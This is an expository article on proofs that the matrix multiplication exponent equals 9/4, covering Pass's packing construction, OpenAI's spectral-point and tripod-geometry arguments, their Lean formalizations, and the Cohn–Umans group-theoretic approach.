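This achieves nothing by itself, because the c differences have c(b + 1) coefficients in total, at least as many as the c + 1 original polynomials had. But when c is at least a + 2b − 1, the telescoping sum has a gap of b or more zeros between the end of AB₁ and the start of z^c AB_(c+1), which leaves room for another middle product. Pass takes a further polynomial Q of length a + b − 1 and adds one of its coefficients to each difference, in the form εqⱼ₋₁z^b. The differences already reach position b, so this doesn't make them longer.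 The sum gains the term εz^b AQ, whose b middle coefficients fall exactly in the gap, so c multiplications by A now give c + 2 outputs.

With a = b = L and c = 3L, hardly any room is left over:

| | Number | Coefficients in the right inputs | Coefficients in the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products actually computed | 3L | 3L² + 3L | 6L² |
| Full products recovered | 3L + 1 | 3L² + L | 6L² − L − 1 |
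| Middle product recovered | 1 | 2L − 1 | L |

The recovered products account for all but one input coefficient and all but one output coefficient. Without the middle product, 2L input coefficients would be unused.

Each computed product has factors of lengths L and L + 1 and takes 2L multiplications, so the step takes 6L² in total. Computing the 3L + 2 outputs separately would take (3L + 2)(2L − 1) = 6L² + L − 2. The step therefore saves L − 2 multiplications, so it saves none at L = 2. The saving is proportionally largest at L = 4, where 96 multiplications replace 98.

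### Turning two per cent into a large factor

The remaining steps lose constant factors that would outweigh such a small gain. Pass enlarges the gain by using polynomials in many variables, with a separate copy of the packing in each variable. The gains multiply, while the later losses grow much more slowly.

For two variables x and y and c = 4, 36 right-hand polynomials form a table with six rows and six columns. Encoding each column in x reduces the six rows to four, and encoding each row in y reduces the six columns to four. Multiplying A by the remaining 16 polynomials, then decoding in y and in x, recovers 36 outputs. With 2d variables, c^(2d) products give (c + 2)^(2d) outputs, a gain of (1 + 2/c)^(2d).

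Not all of these outputs are usable, because repeating the procedure requires outputs of the same kind as the products that went in, and the outputs mix full and middle products. Pass therefore uses the original packing in half the variables and its mirror image in the other half. The mirror image exchanges the right input with the output, and gives c + 1 middle products and one full product from c middle products. In the example, all 16 computed products are full in x and middle in y. Of the 36 outputs, 25 also have that form, and one is middle in x and full in y, which is equivalent after renaming the variables. The other ten are full in both variables or middle in both, and Pass discards them. With 2d variables, at least a fraction 1/(d + 1) of the outputs is usable. For fixed c, the gain grows exponentially with d, so this loss eventually becomes negligible.

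### Giving each product its own left factor

All the outputs share the left factor A, but a recursive matrix algorithm needs independent products. Suppose the packing produces w usable outputs from u = c^(2d) products. Pass requires w independent products, in which a left factor Aᵢ multiplies a row of w polynomials Bᵢ,₀, …, Bᵢ,w₋₁.

He introduces a new variable ξ and combines all the left factors into one polynomial A(ξ) that takes the value Aᵢ at ξ = i. For each i, he combines the entries of the i-th row into a polynomial Bᵢ(ξ) that takes the value Bᵢ,ⱼ at ξ = i + εj. A(ξ) and each Bᵢ(ξ) have degree at most w − 1, so each product A(ξ)Bᵢ(ξ) has degree at most 2w − 2, and its values at 2w − 1 points determine it. At each of these points, a single left factor, the value of A(ξ), multiplies w right-hand polynomials, so the packing applies.

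After recovering the polynomials A(ξ)Bᵢ(ξ), Pass evaluates them at ξ = i + εj. The w points for each i are distinct, so each can correspond to a different entry Bᵢ,ⱼ, but as ε goes to 0 they all approach i, where the left factor is Aᵢ. The result is AᵢBᵢ,ⱼ up to an error that vanishes with ε. Pass writes that OpenAI's coding tool Codex proposed these points after he asked it for a proof modeled on a decoding method for error-correcting codes. OpenAI's manuscript uses a finite Fourier transform for the same purpose.

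The procedure applies the packing 2w − 1 times, so requiring independence less than doubles the number of products. In each application, the u computed products share their left factor, so their right-hand polynomials can be placed side by side in a single row. Fewer than 2w products with rows of width u therefore replace w products with rows of width w. The polynomials are slightly longer, and the rows are narrower by a factor of about (1 + 2/c)^(2d).

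### Shrinking all three dimensions

A product of an n×m matrix and an m×p matrix has three dimensions, and the step above reduces only p. Exchanging the two inputs gives a step that reduces n, and exchanging the left input with the output gives one that reduces m. Pass combines all three steps on separate variables (6d in total), and so reduces n, m and p together.

So far only the right-hand polynomials have grown. If this continued, the two lengths would become increasingly unequal and the gain would disappear. But the combined product contains every arrangement of the two inputs and the output equally often, so exchanging a and b only renames its variables. Each round therefore lengthens b, exchanges a and b, and lengthens the new b, so that both lengths grow from L to about (1 + 3/(c − 1))L. The 3 comes from the gap condition, which requires the c shifts in a chain to cover a + 2b − 1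 positions, or about 3L. The denominator is c − 1 rather than c because one of the two polynomials has already grown by the second lengthening.

The first round starts with polynomials of length 1, that is, an ordinary matrix product. Each round divides the side length of the matrices by about (1 + 2/c)^(4d) and multiplies the number of products by 64, a factor of two for each of the three exchanged versions in each of the two steps. After the last round, interpolation turns each polynomial product into (2L − 1)^(6d) products of small matrices. Each round therefore multiplies the final number of small matrix products by about 64 · (1 + 3/(c − 1))^(6d).

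The exponent now follows as it did for Strassen's algorithm. For large d, the factor 64 no longer matters, and neither do the discarded outputs. Dividing the logarithm of the cost factor by the logarithm of the reduction in size shows that any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

is attainable.

| Length of chain, c | Outputs from c products | Threshold for the exponent |
|---|---|---|
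| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.691 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.495 |
| 10 | 12 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 102 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 2.251 |
| limit | | 9/4 |

A chain of length 10 already gives a better bound than any from the laser method. For large c the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the threshold tends to 3/2 · 3/2 = 9/4. One factor of 3/2 is the ratio of the number of variables, 6d, to the exponent of the reduction, 4d. The other comes from the packing, which lengthens the polynomials by a fraction 3/c and produces a fraction 2/c more outputs.

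Without the product in the gap, the chain would need to cover only about 2L positions but would yield just one additional output. The rate would then be 2 instead of 3/2, and the same formula would give an exponent of 3/2 · 2 = 3, no better than the textbook method.

Pass notes that his framework also accepts other packings, and that one with a rate of 4/3 would give exponent 2. The lower bound on ω rules this out because it implies that no packing that fits his framework can have a rate below 3/2. Before that bound appeared, Amanov and colleagues had already proved that no combination of OpenAI's own ingredients gives an exponent below 9/4.

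Pass finishes by choosing any number τ above 9/4 and fixing c, d and the number of rounds. This gives him one identity that multiplies very large v × v matrices using fewer than v^τ multiplications. Dario Bini's 1980 method for removing ε makes the identity exact, and one then applies it recursively to blocks, as Strassen did with his.

### OpenAI's proof through spectral points

OpenAI proved the upper bound without constructing an identity. It showed that every spectral point φ satisfies P₁₂ + P₂₃ + P₃₁ ≤ 9/4, which is enough by Strassen's duality theorem. Amanov and colleagues explain the argument, as does *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026).

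Let s = P₁₂ + P₂₃ + P₃₁. To avoid treating the three sides separately, let v(T) be the geometric mean of the values of φ on the six tensors obtained by permuting the sides of T. Then v(⟨1,1,n⟩) = n^(s/3). We rescale v to F(T) = v(T)^(3/s) so that F(⟨1,1,n⟩) = n. Two copies of T with a shared left input are the same as T ⊗ ⟨1,1,2⟩, so the value of F on them is exactly 2F(T).

If two different tensors S and T share a left input, F of the pair is at least F(S) + F(T). The proof takes N copies of the pair and keeps the combinations in which S occurs k times and T occurs N − k times. There are h = (N choose k) of these, and they all share a left input. OpenAI's separation step converts fewer than 2h copies of this bundle into h independent tensors, each with an additional factor ⟨1,1,h⟩. Pass also lost less than a factor of two in making left factors independent. Up to that constant, F of the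 bundle is therefore at least h · F(S)^k · F(T)^(N−k), which is one of the N + 1 terms in the binomial expansion of (F(S) + F(T))^N. With k chosen to make this term largest, it is at least the total divided by N + 1, and taking N-th roots as N grows gives the claim. Xie calls this a "shared-leg entropy inequality" and counts it among the new tools in OpenAI's release.

Now let F(a,b) stand for the value of F on the product of polynomials of lengths a and b. Three facts constrain it:

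- Interpolation gives F(a,a) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/s).
- Tripling, the three-for-one step, gives 3F(a,b) ≤ F(a, 3b + a − 1). The middle product counts as much as a full one, because v ignores the order of the sides.
- Concavity gives F(a,b+1) + F(a,b−1) ≤ 2F(a,b). It comes from a degeneration that uses two multiplications of a polynomial by polynomials of length b to multiply it by one of length b + 1 and one of length b − 1.

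By concavity, each coefficient added to the second polynomial raises F by no more than the one before. Lengthening that polynomial from b to 3b + a − 1 coefficients adds 2b + a − 1 of them, which by tripling raise F by at least 2F(a,b) in total. The first must therefore raise F by at least the average, 2F(a,b)/(2b + a − 1). When b = a, this is an increase of at least about 2/(3a) times F(a,a). Adding one coefficient to both polynomials raises F by at least about 4/(3a) times F(a,a), so F(a,a) grows at least roughly like a^(4/3).

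*Semidirect sums of tensors* gives the precise inequality, F(a,a) ≥ a^(4/3) for every a. F(a,a) is also at most (2a − 1)^(3/s). For large a, the two bounds are compatible only if 4/3 ≤ 3/s, so s ≤ 9/4.

The number 2/3 has the same role here as in Pass's chains, where lengthening the polynomials by 3/c gave 2/c more outputs. OpenAI starts from the wasteful step that more than triples the length, and uses concavity to deduce how much a single coefficient must contribute. Pass constructs the small step explicitly. His proof is longer, but it gives coefficients that could be written down.

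*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) keeps OpenAI's degenerations of polynomial products but replaces the spectral points with a direct inequality for tensors that share a side.

### From the complex numbers to every field

OpenAI stated its theorem only for the complex numbers, and so does its computer-checked version in the proof language Lean, but nothing in the argument depends on that choice. On 22 October, Amanov and colleagues published a version that works over every field, as does the later proof by Doğan and colleagues.

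The only difficulty is that interpolation needs 2a − 1 different points, and arithmetic modulo 2, for example, has only two numbers. But we can interpolate in a larger field, because every field sits inside an infinite field of the same characteristic, and ω depends only on the characteristic. The characteristic is the smallest number of ones that add up to zero, or 0 if no number of them does. *Semidirect sums of tensors* adds that, with some care, the bound even holds for schemes whose coefficients are all integers, if an approximate scheme for polynomial products replaces interpolation.

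Pass's identities have rational coefficients. Multiplying by a common denominator turns them into an algorithm that multiplies integer matrices without approximating complex numbers. If the entries have B bits, the intermediate numbers have only on the order of B + log n bits, so handling longer integers doesn't cancel out the saving in operations. The AI system Aristotle generated a Lean version of Pass's result in about 3,600 lines, compared with about 20,700 for OpenAI's, though OpenAI's includes much general-purpose material.

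### Why nobody will run these algorithms

Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", a common term for methods that win only on inputs too large to exist. A round pays off only when the gain from the packing outweighs the factor 64 and the discarded outputs. By the formulas in his proof, the least demanding choice that beats even the textbook method is c = 4 with 222 variables, which requires matrices with sides of more than 10^100. Such a matrix has over 10^200 entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Exponents close to 9/4 require longer chains and many more variables, and therefore still larger matrices. Xie notes that OpenAI's proof doesn't give any matrix size at which its method would be competitive.

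A better arrangement might reduce these sizes, since Pass chose his parameters to keep the proof short, not for speed. But the packing gains at most about two per cent per variable when each polynomial grows by a single coefficient, so it takes many variables to reach a useful factor. By comparison, Strassen's scheme saves an eighth of the multiplications on 2×2 matrices.

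## The lower bound: why no algorithm beats 9/4

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, a 111-page manuscript that proves ω = 9/4 over every field. It also proves, as Maier reports, that for every n ≥ 2 an arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n×n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For n = 1,024 this bound is about 2.97 million, while the product has about 1.05 million entries. Strassen's recursion uses 282 million multiplications at that size, so the theorem leaves room for much better algorithms at any size used in practice.

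By duality, ω is the largest total P₁₂ + P₂₃ + P₃₁ of any spectral point. *Semidirect sums of tensors* adds that some spectral point attains this maximum. The theorem therefore amounts to the existence of a spectral point with total 9/4. OpenAI's approach to such points comes from an 86-page companion manuscript of the same day, *Euclidean geometry in the asymptotic spectrum of tensors*, which treats the quantities P₁₂, P₂₃ and P₃₁ as distances.

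### A ceiling on the three prices

Put the three prices into a symmetric 3×3 matrix P with zeros on the diagonal, and let J be the 3×3 matrix of ones. The entries of J − 2P are:

| | Side 1 | Side 2 | Side 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side 1 | 1 | 1 − 2P₁₂ | 1 − 2P₃₁ |
| Side 2 | 1 − 2P₁₂ | 1 | 1 − 2P₂₃ |
| Side 3 | 1 − 2P₃₁ | 1 − 2P₂₃ | 1 |

In October Zhou proved, in *Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors via Completely Positive Bounds* (2026), that xᵀ(J − 2P)x ≥ 0 for every spectral point and every vector x without negative entries. A matrix with this property is called copositive. Multiplied out, the inequality reads

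4(x₁x₂P₁₂ + x₂x₃P₂₃ + x₃x₁P₃₁) ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)².

For x = (1, 1, 0) it gives P₁₂ ≤ 1, which also follows from the rules for spectral points. For x = (1, 1, 1) it gives 4(P₁₂ + P₂₃ + P₃₁) ≤ 9, so the total is at most 9/4. This is OpenAI's October upper bound in another form.

The inequality also determines what the prices must be if the total reaches 9/4. Take x = (1 + t, 1, 1) for a small number t, positive or negative. The right side minus the left side is then

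(3 + t)² − 9 − 4t(P₁₂ + P₃₁) = t(6 − 4(P₁₂ + P₃₁)) + t².

If 6 − 4(P₁₂ + P₃₁) were not zero, a small t of the right sign would make this negative. So P₁₂ + P₃₁ = 3/2. The same argument for the other two sides gives P₁₂ + P₂₃ = P₂₃ + P₃₁ = 3/2, and therefore P₁₂ = P₂₃ = P₃₁ = 3/4.

Three numbers that satisfy the inequality do not by themselves define a spectral point, because a spectral point assigns a value to every tensor and these numbers fix its value only on matrix products. Zhou notes that upper bounds of this kind restrict all spectral points but do not produce one that attains the bound. Duality alone does not produce one either, because a spectral point whose three numbers are all 3/4 exists exactly when no algorithm beats 9/4, which is the statement to be proved.

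### Prices as distances

In OpenAI's companion manuscript, each side of a tensor sits at a point in space. The price of a bit that two sides share is the distance between their points, so the triangle inequality for prices becomes the ordinary one for distances. The space must also come with a price for every other tensor at every placement of its sides. These prices have to be consistent:

- Linear maps on the individual sides never raise the price.
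- The price of a product of two tensors is the sum of their prices.
- Two sides at the same point count as a single side.

Zhou calls a space with such prices a spectral space.

To get a spectral point from three points in such a space, one has to choose the right unit. The unit tensor ⟨2⟩ is a single bit that all three sides share, and every spectral point gives it the price 1. In a spectral space, the price of this common bit depends on where the three points lie. Call it δ. Dividing every price by δ turns the placement into a spectral point, whose total is

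P₁₂ + P₂₃ + P₃₁ = (perimeter of the triangle) / δ.

The perimeter measures ⟨2,2,2⟩, which consists of one bit on each edge, and δ measures a bit shared by the three corners, which doubles the number of scalar multiplications. A lower bound on ω therefore requires a triangle with a large perimeter and a small δ.

The ratio of the perimeter to δ can vary only between 2 and 9/4. Many copies of ⟨2,2,2⟩ yield four independent multiplications per copy, or two common bits. Three edge bits thus yield at least two common bits, and 2δ can't exceed the perimeter. By Zhou's inequality, δ is at least 4/9 of the perimeter.

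### Why a flat triangle gives only 2

The companion's main theorem makes ordinary Euclidean space, in any number of dimensions, into a spectral space. The price of a bit that several points share is the mean width of the set they form: one projects the points onto a line in a random direction and averages the length of the shadow, in units that make a segment cost its own length. As Zhou writes it, the price for a finite set S is

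μ(S) = √(2π) · E[max ⟨g, x⟩ over x in S],

where the coordinates of g are independent standard normal random numbers, ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product of g and x, and E is the average over g.

For three points, this price can be computed without integration. On a line, the largest of the three gaps between the shadows is the sum of the other two, so the length of the whole shadow is half the sum of the gaps. This is true in every direction and therefore on average, so the price of the common bit is exactly half the perimeter. *AI首次自己造出数学新理论！OpenAI给张量「定价」，挑战六大课题* (闻乐, 2026) gives the same rule. An equilateral triangle with sides of length 2 has perimeter 6 and a common bit of price 3, so its total is 2. Every other Euclidean triangle has the same total.

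The three values Pᵢⱼ from a Euclidean triangle are those of Strassen's support functionals, which set Pᵢⱼ = θᵢ + θⱼ for weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ that add up to 1. The weight θᵢ is the distance from corner i to the point where the inscribed circle touches either side meeting there, divided by half the perimeter. Each side is the sum of the distances from its two corners to the point where the circle touches it. For matrix multiplication, the Euclidean theory therefore gives only the values that Strassen already had.

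It still allows a kind of sharing that has no physical counterpart. 网易's *比黎曼猜想更轰动？* (2026) recounts an illustration by Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI researcher, in which three cities lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The shortest cable network joins each city to a junction in the middle and has a total length of √3, about 1.73. In the Euclidean price system, the price of a common bit is only 1.5, because three edge bits, at a total price of 3, yield two common bits. Giving a copy of the bit to a fourth city inside the triangle doesn't raise the price, because the city doesn't change the triangle's width in any direction.

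### The tripod

A tripod is a space made of three segments, or arms, that meet at one end. If each arm has length 1, the distance between any two tips is 2, because the path runs along one arm to the centre and out along another. The three distances add up to 6, as in an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. But in the spectral space that OpenAI found, a bit shared by the three tips counts as 8/3 instead of 3. Dividing the total distance by 8/3 gives 6 ÷ 8/3 = 9/4, to which each pair of tips contributes 2 ÷ 8/3 = 3/4.

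The distances between the tips therefore don't determine δ, the amount needed to supply a common bit. In the tripod, the two obvious methods each need 3 per common bit. One runs a wire from the centre to every tip and keeps only the cases in which all three wires carry the same bit. The other uses 6 to extract two common bits from three edge bits. The true value is 8/3, which is the lowest possible because δ can't be less than 4/9 of 6.

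The difference in shape comes from the tripod's centre. In the equilateral triangle, the centre is 2/√3, about 1.15, from each corner, so going from one corner to another through the centre is a detour. The tripod's centre is 1 from each tip and lies on every path between two tips. No Euclidean space contains four points with these distances, because a single point would have to be the midpoint of all three sides.

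The tripod also gives matrix multiplication the largest value that any tensor of the same dimensions can have at this spectral point. Suppose N one-bit wires run from the centre to each tip, with a total value of 3N. A suitable linear map at the centre turns them into any tensor with at most 2^N coordinates on each side, so no such tensor has a value above 3N. For even N, the product of square matrices with 2^(N/2) rows is such a tensor, and its value is 6 · N/2 = 3N.

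Zhou has since worked out exactly which triples of prices occur. For all of them, xᵀ(J − 2P)x ≥ 0 even when x has negative entries. Since J − 2P has ones on its diagonal, this means that there are three unit vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ whose inner products are its entries. Each price is then a quarter of the squared distance between two of these vectors, and adding the three gives

P₁₂ + P₂₃ + P₃₁ = (9 − |u₁ + u₂ + u₃|²) / 4.

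Every choice of unit vectors for which this total is at least 2 comes from a spectral point.

| Spectral point | P₁₂ | P₂₃ | P₃₁ | Total | Length of u₁ + u₂ + u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening rank for side 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 2 | 1 |
| Equilateral triangle | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tripod with equal arms | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/4 | 0 |

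For the equilateral triangle, the unit vectors point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to three of its four corners. For the tripod, they lie in a plane at 120° to each other and sum to zero. The total can't exceed 9/4 because the length of a sum of vectors can't be negative.

### Spaces of nonpositive curvature

Euclidean space and the tripod are both CAT(0) spaces, also called spaces of nonpositive curvature. In such a space, any two points are joined by a shortest path, and every triangle is at least as thin as the Euclidean triangle with the same side lengths. When all three sides have length 2, the distance from a corner to the midpoint of the opposite side is √3, about 1.73, in the Euclidean triangle and 1 in the tripod. The triangle inequality allows no smaller distance, since the midpoint is 1 from the two nearest tips and those are 2 from the third. So for these side lengths,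 the Euclidean triangle is the fattest possible in a CAT(0) space and the tripod is the thinnest.

OpenAI proved that every spectral point, including those nobody has written down, comes from points in a CAT(0) space with compatible values. For only three points, the result adds no information, because any three distances that satisfy the triangle inequality fit into a flat plane. It becomes informative with more points, which OpenAI's extension theorem supplies. The theorem extends a spectral point for tensors with three sides to tensors with additional sides, without changing the values already fixed. Each new side becomes a new point in the space.

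With the new points, one can find the price of a network of tensors with internal nodes by keeping the outer sides fixed and moving the internal nodes to minimize the total length of the wires. In Zhou's formulation, this minimum equals the highest price per copy of any tensor that linear maps at the internal nodes can produce from many copies of the network. For the wires from the centre of the tripod, for example, moving the central node a distance t along one arm shortens one wire by t and lengthens the other two by t each. The total is therefore smallest when the node is at the centre, where it equals 3.

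Anand (2026), in *The Asymptotic Rank of the Five-Cycle Tensor*, uses the curvature to improve a bound for the five-cycle tensor, which represents the trace of a product of five n×n matrices. Zhou's inequality and the triangle inequality alone show that its asymptotic rank is at most n^(25/6), an exponent of about 4.167. Five points in a CAT(0) space satisfy a further inequality between their sides and diagonals, which Anand used to lower the exponent to its exact value, 49/12, or about 4.083. The argument needs OpenAI's theorem for all spectral points, since an upper bound on asymptotic rank has to hold at every one of them.

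### From a faster algorithm to an impossible network

None of this yet shows that the price system for the tripod exists. OpenAI's proof assumes the opposite, that some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin, and derives a contradiction about networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. The main steps, following Maier's outline and Zhou's account of the extension theorem, are these:

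| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Duality | An algorithm with exponent below 9/4 | A limit below 9/4 on the total of every spectral point |
| Extension | Any spectral point for three-sided tensors | Distances and prices for networks with further nodes, in a CAT(0) space |
| Compression | A network that tests lists for distinct words | A cheaper network for the same test |
| Repetition | The compressed network | A network whose cost falls below a proved minimum |

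A tensor network is a set of small tensors joined by shared indices. Its value is the sum, over all settings of the internal indices, of the product of the tensors' matching entries. In OpenAI's networks every index is a bit, and each tensor has at most three indices. For example, an AND gate is a 2×2×2 array with a one wherever the third bit is the AND of the other two, and zeros elsewhere. If every tensor is a gate, the inputs determine all the internal bits, so exactly one setting contributes to the sum and the network computes the same function as the circuit made of those gates. General networks can do more, because their entries can be any numbers in the field and terms with opposite signs can cancel.

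The network for the contradiction takes a list of words, each a string of w bits, and determines whether they all differ. They do in the list 00, 01, 10, 11, but not in 00, 01, 01, 11. The network can sort the list, which puts equal words next to each other, and then compare neighbours. The best sorting networks, which Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi introduced in 1983, sort N words with on the order of N log N comparisons. Each comparison needs a number of gates proportional to w. Since the input has Nw bits, the network uses on the order of log N gates per input bit. N words can all differ only if w is at least log₂ N, so for lists where this is possible, the number of gates per input bit is at most proportional to w.

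OpenAI proved, with the help of companion manuscripts, that the computation needed per input bit can't fall below a fixed positive power of the word length. The networks may therefore improve on sorting, but only by a limited amount. The bound also holds when one network tests many lists at once and shares work between them. The compression needs a bound this strong because spectral points describe the computation per copy when many copies are computed together, not the computation needed for a single copy.

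The compression is the longest part of the manuscript. If an algorithm beat 9/4, no spectral space could contain a tripod whose common bit has value 8/3, since dividing the tripod's values by 8/3 would give a spectral point with total 9/4. OpenAI uses this geometric restriction to compress actual networks. The method introduces special arrays called sphere tensors, and carries out sorting and table lookup inside the networks. The compressed network performs the same test as before, so it can be compressed again. After enough rounds, it would need less computation per input bit than the proved minimum, so no such algorithm exists.

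The proof derives a lower bound for matrix multiplication from the hardness of a seemingly unrelated problem about lists. Researchers had previously looked for an obstruction within the matrix multiplication tensor itself. OpenAI instead showed that fast matrix multiplication would have impossible consequences elsewhere. Complexity theorists often argue this way to show that one problem is at least as hard as another. The hardness of the other problem is usually only a conjecture, but OpenAI proved it in this case.

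The argument also doesn't require specifying the spectral point on every tensor in advance. Once the contradiction rules out a matrix multiplication exponent below 9/4, duality guarantees that the spectral point exists, and Zhou's inequality forces each of its three exponents to be 3/4.

### What the Lean proof covers

OpenAI also formalized this result in Lean. The formal theorem covers programs that start from constants and the entries of the two matrices, and can add, subtract and multiply. Each operation counts as one step, and the outputs must equal the entries of the product as polynomials, not just for particular inputs. The exponent is the infimum of the growth rates that such programs can achieve, and the theorem is that it equals 9/4 over every field. The formalization also includes exact statements for rectangular matrices.

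Maier points out that this differs from the theorem in the manuscript, which allows division and gives the explicit bound n^(9/4)/2. Two classical arguments close the gap. Strassen showed in 1973 that, over an infinite field, division gives no advantage in programs for matrix multiplication. He chooses input values at which no denominator in the program is zero and measures all inputs from those values. Every intermediate result then becomes a power series with constant, linear, quadratic and higher terms. The quadratic part of the final output is the matrix product AB, so he can discard all terms above degree 2.

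Suppose the program divides f by g. Write f₀, f₁ and f₂ for the constant, linear and quadratic parts of f, and similarly for g, and rescale so that g₀ = 1. The parts of the quotient q are

- q₀ = f₀,
- q₁ = f₁ − f₀g₁,
- q₂ = f₂ − f₀g₂ − q₁g₁.

Since f₀ is a constant, multiplying by it isn't counted. The only counted multiplication is q₁g₁, which replaces the division. Similarly, each multiplication of two intermediate results f and g requires only one counted multiplication, f₁g₁. The new program uses no divisions, and at most as many multiplications as the old one had multiplications and divisions combined.

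Each remaining multiplication has two linear factors, and each factor may mix entries of A with entries of B. The multiplication therefore has the form (a + b)(a′ + b′), where a and a′ come from A, and b and b′ from B. Only the terms ab′ and ba′ can contribute to AB, and ba′ = a′b because the entries are numbers, so two products of the kind Strassen used in 1969 can replace the multiplication. A program with r multiplications and divisions thus gives a scheme with at most 2r such products. Since ω = 9/4, any such scheme needs at least n^(9/4) products, so 2r ≥ n^(9/4), which is the bound in the manuscript.

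Over a finite field, there may be no inputs at which all denominators are nonzero. But the program also works over any larger field, including infinite ones. The formal theorem holds over every field, so the bound carries over. The explicit constant and the use of division therefore follow from the checked exponent in a few lines, without the long argument about networks.

### A consequence for Boolean circuits

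A Boolean circuit is a special case of a tensor network, so the lower bound for list distinctness also applies to circuits. Zhou credits Weis with the resulting theorem, a superlinear lower bound for Boolean circuits whose gates have two inputs, meaning that the number of gates grows faster than any constant times the number of input bits. Earlier work on explicit functions had only improved the constant. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved a bound of about 3.1 gates per input bit.

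The circuit bound follows because any circuit can be converted into a network. Each gate becomes one node, and each extra copy of a bit adds one node, whose array forces its three bits to be equal. A circuit with G gates therefore becomes a network whose size is proportional to G plus the number of inputs. If the number of nodes per input bit is at least a fixed power of w, the number of gates per input bit must also grow with w.

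Zhou recovers Weis's bound using exact networks of bits and extends it to particular encodings of SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. The bound also holds when the formula is guaranteed to have at most one such assignment. These bounds are still very far from the superpolynomial bounds that would separate P from NP.

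They also don't determine the exponent of matrix multiplication for Boolean circuits. Sorting solves the list problem on n input bits with on the order of n log n gates, so no lower bound for that problem can exceed n by more than a logarithmic factor. Proving that Boolean matrix multiplication has exponent 9/4 would require showing that a problem with about m² input bits needs roughly m^(9/4) gates, which is the number of inputs to the power 9/8.

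## The Cohn–Umans approach and the conjectures that would have given exponent 2

Most of the conjectures that would have implied ω = 2 grew out of Cohn and Umans's 2003 paper *A Group-theoretic Approach to Fast Matrix Multiplication*, which proposed multiplying matrices inside an algebra built from a finite group. Two years later, they and two collaborators stated two conjectures about finite sets, either of which would have implied ω = 2. One was disproved in 2016, ten years before ω was known, and the other remained open until OpenAI published its lower bound.

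### Writing matrices into a group

A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element 1 and an inverse for every element. The group algebra C[G] of a group G consists of formal sums such as 2g + 3h, with a complex coefficient for each group element. To multiply two sums, one expands the brackets, multiplying the coefficients as numbers and the group elements in G. If G is cyclic, its elements are the powers of a single element z, and this is polynomial multiplication with exponents added modulo the size of the group. If the group is large enough, no exponent wraps around, and the result is the ordinary product of the two polynomials.

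To multiply matrices A and B, Cohn and Umans choose three subsets S, T and U of G. The elements of S label the rows of A, those of T label the columns of A and the rows of B, and those of U label the columns of B. The entry aₛₜ becomes the coefficient of s⁻¹t, and bₜᵤ becomes the coefficient of t⁻¹u. In the product, the term aₛₜbₜ′ᵤ contributes to the coefficient of s⁻¹t·t′⁻¹u. If t = t′, this element is s⁻¹u, whose coefficient collects all the terms of the (s, u) entry of AB.

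The method works if no other term lands there. This is the triple product property: for s, s′ in S, t, t′ in T and u, u′ in U, the equation

s′s⁻¹ · tt′⁻¹ · uu′⁻¹ = 1

holds only when s = s′, t = t′ and u = u′. In terms of tensors, as *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication* (2018) describes it, one sets some variables of the group's multiplication tensor to zero, and a matrix multiplication tensor remains.

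The group S₃, the six permutations of three objects, is a simple example. It is the smallest non-abelian group, meaning one in which the order of multiplication matters. Let p swap the first two objects, q the last two, and r the first and third. Take S = {1, p}, T = {1, q} and U = {1, r}. These are subgroups, so the triple product property just requires that a product of one element from each equals 1 only when all three elements are 1. The property holds because a product of swaps can equal 1 only if the number of swaps is even, so any other product equal to 1 would contain exactly two of p, q and r, and the product of two different swaps is never 1.

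The two matrices become

- a₁₁ + a₁₂q + a₂₁p + a₂₂pq,
- b₁₁ + b₁₂r + b₂₁q + b₂₂qr.

In S₃ we have qr = pq and pqr = q, so the 16 terms of the product collect on six elements:

| Group element | Coefficient in the product | Entry of AB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁ | top left |
| r | a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ | top right |
| p | a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁ | bottom left |
| pr | a₂₁b₁₂ + a₂₂b₂₂ | bottom right |
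| q | a₁₁b₂₁ + a₁₂b₁₁ + a₂₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₂ | none |
| pq | a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₁₂ + a₂₁b₂₁ + a₂₂b₁₁ | none |

### The Fourier transform and the main inequality

The remaining step is to multiply quickly in the group algebra C[G]. A representation of dimension d assigns a d×d matrix to each group element so that products of elements correspond to products of matrices. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all these matrices into smaller blocks. The Fourier transform of G uses all its irreducible representations, of dimensions d₁, d₂, …. It turns an element of C[G] into a list of matrices of these sizes, and a product in C[G] into separate products of matching matrices. The squares of the dimensions add up to |G|, the number of elements of G. Since the transform is linear, it does not affect the exponent, just as the additions in Strassen's algorithm do not. Xie calls the finite Fourier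 transform in OpenAI's upper-bound proof the "Cohn-Umans DFT".

So if subsets of sizes n₁, n₂ and n₃ have the triple product property, ⟨n₁,n₂,n₃⟩ is a restriction of the direct sum of the tensors ⟨dᵢ,dᵢ,dᵢ⟩. This gives the main inequality of the approach:

(n₁n₂n₃)^(ω/3) ≤ Σ dᵢ^ω

Cohn and Umans prove the inequality by taking high powers of both sides. It also follows from duality, as Schönhage's inequality does, except that the three dimensions may differ. Since the group can also multiply matrices with these dimensions in any order, one multiplies the inequalities for ⟨n₁,n₂,n₃⟩, ⟨n₂,n₃,n₁⟩ and ⟨n₃,n₁,n₂⟩ and takes the cube root.

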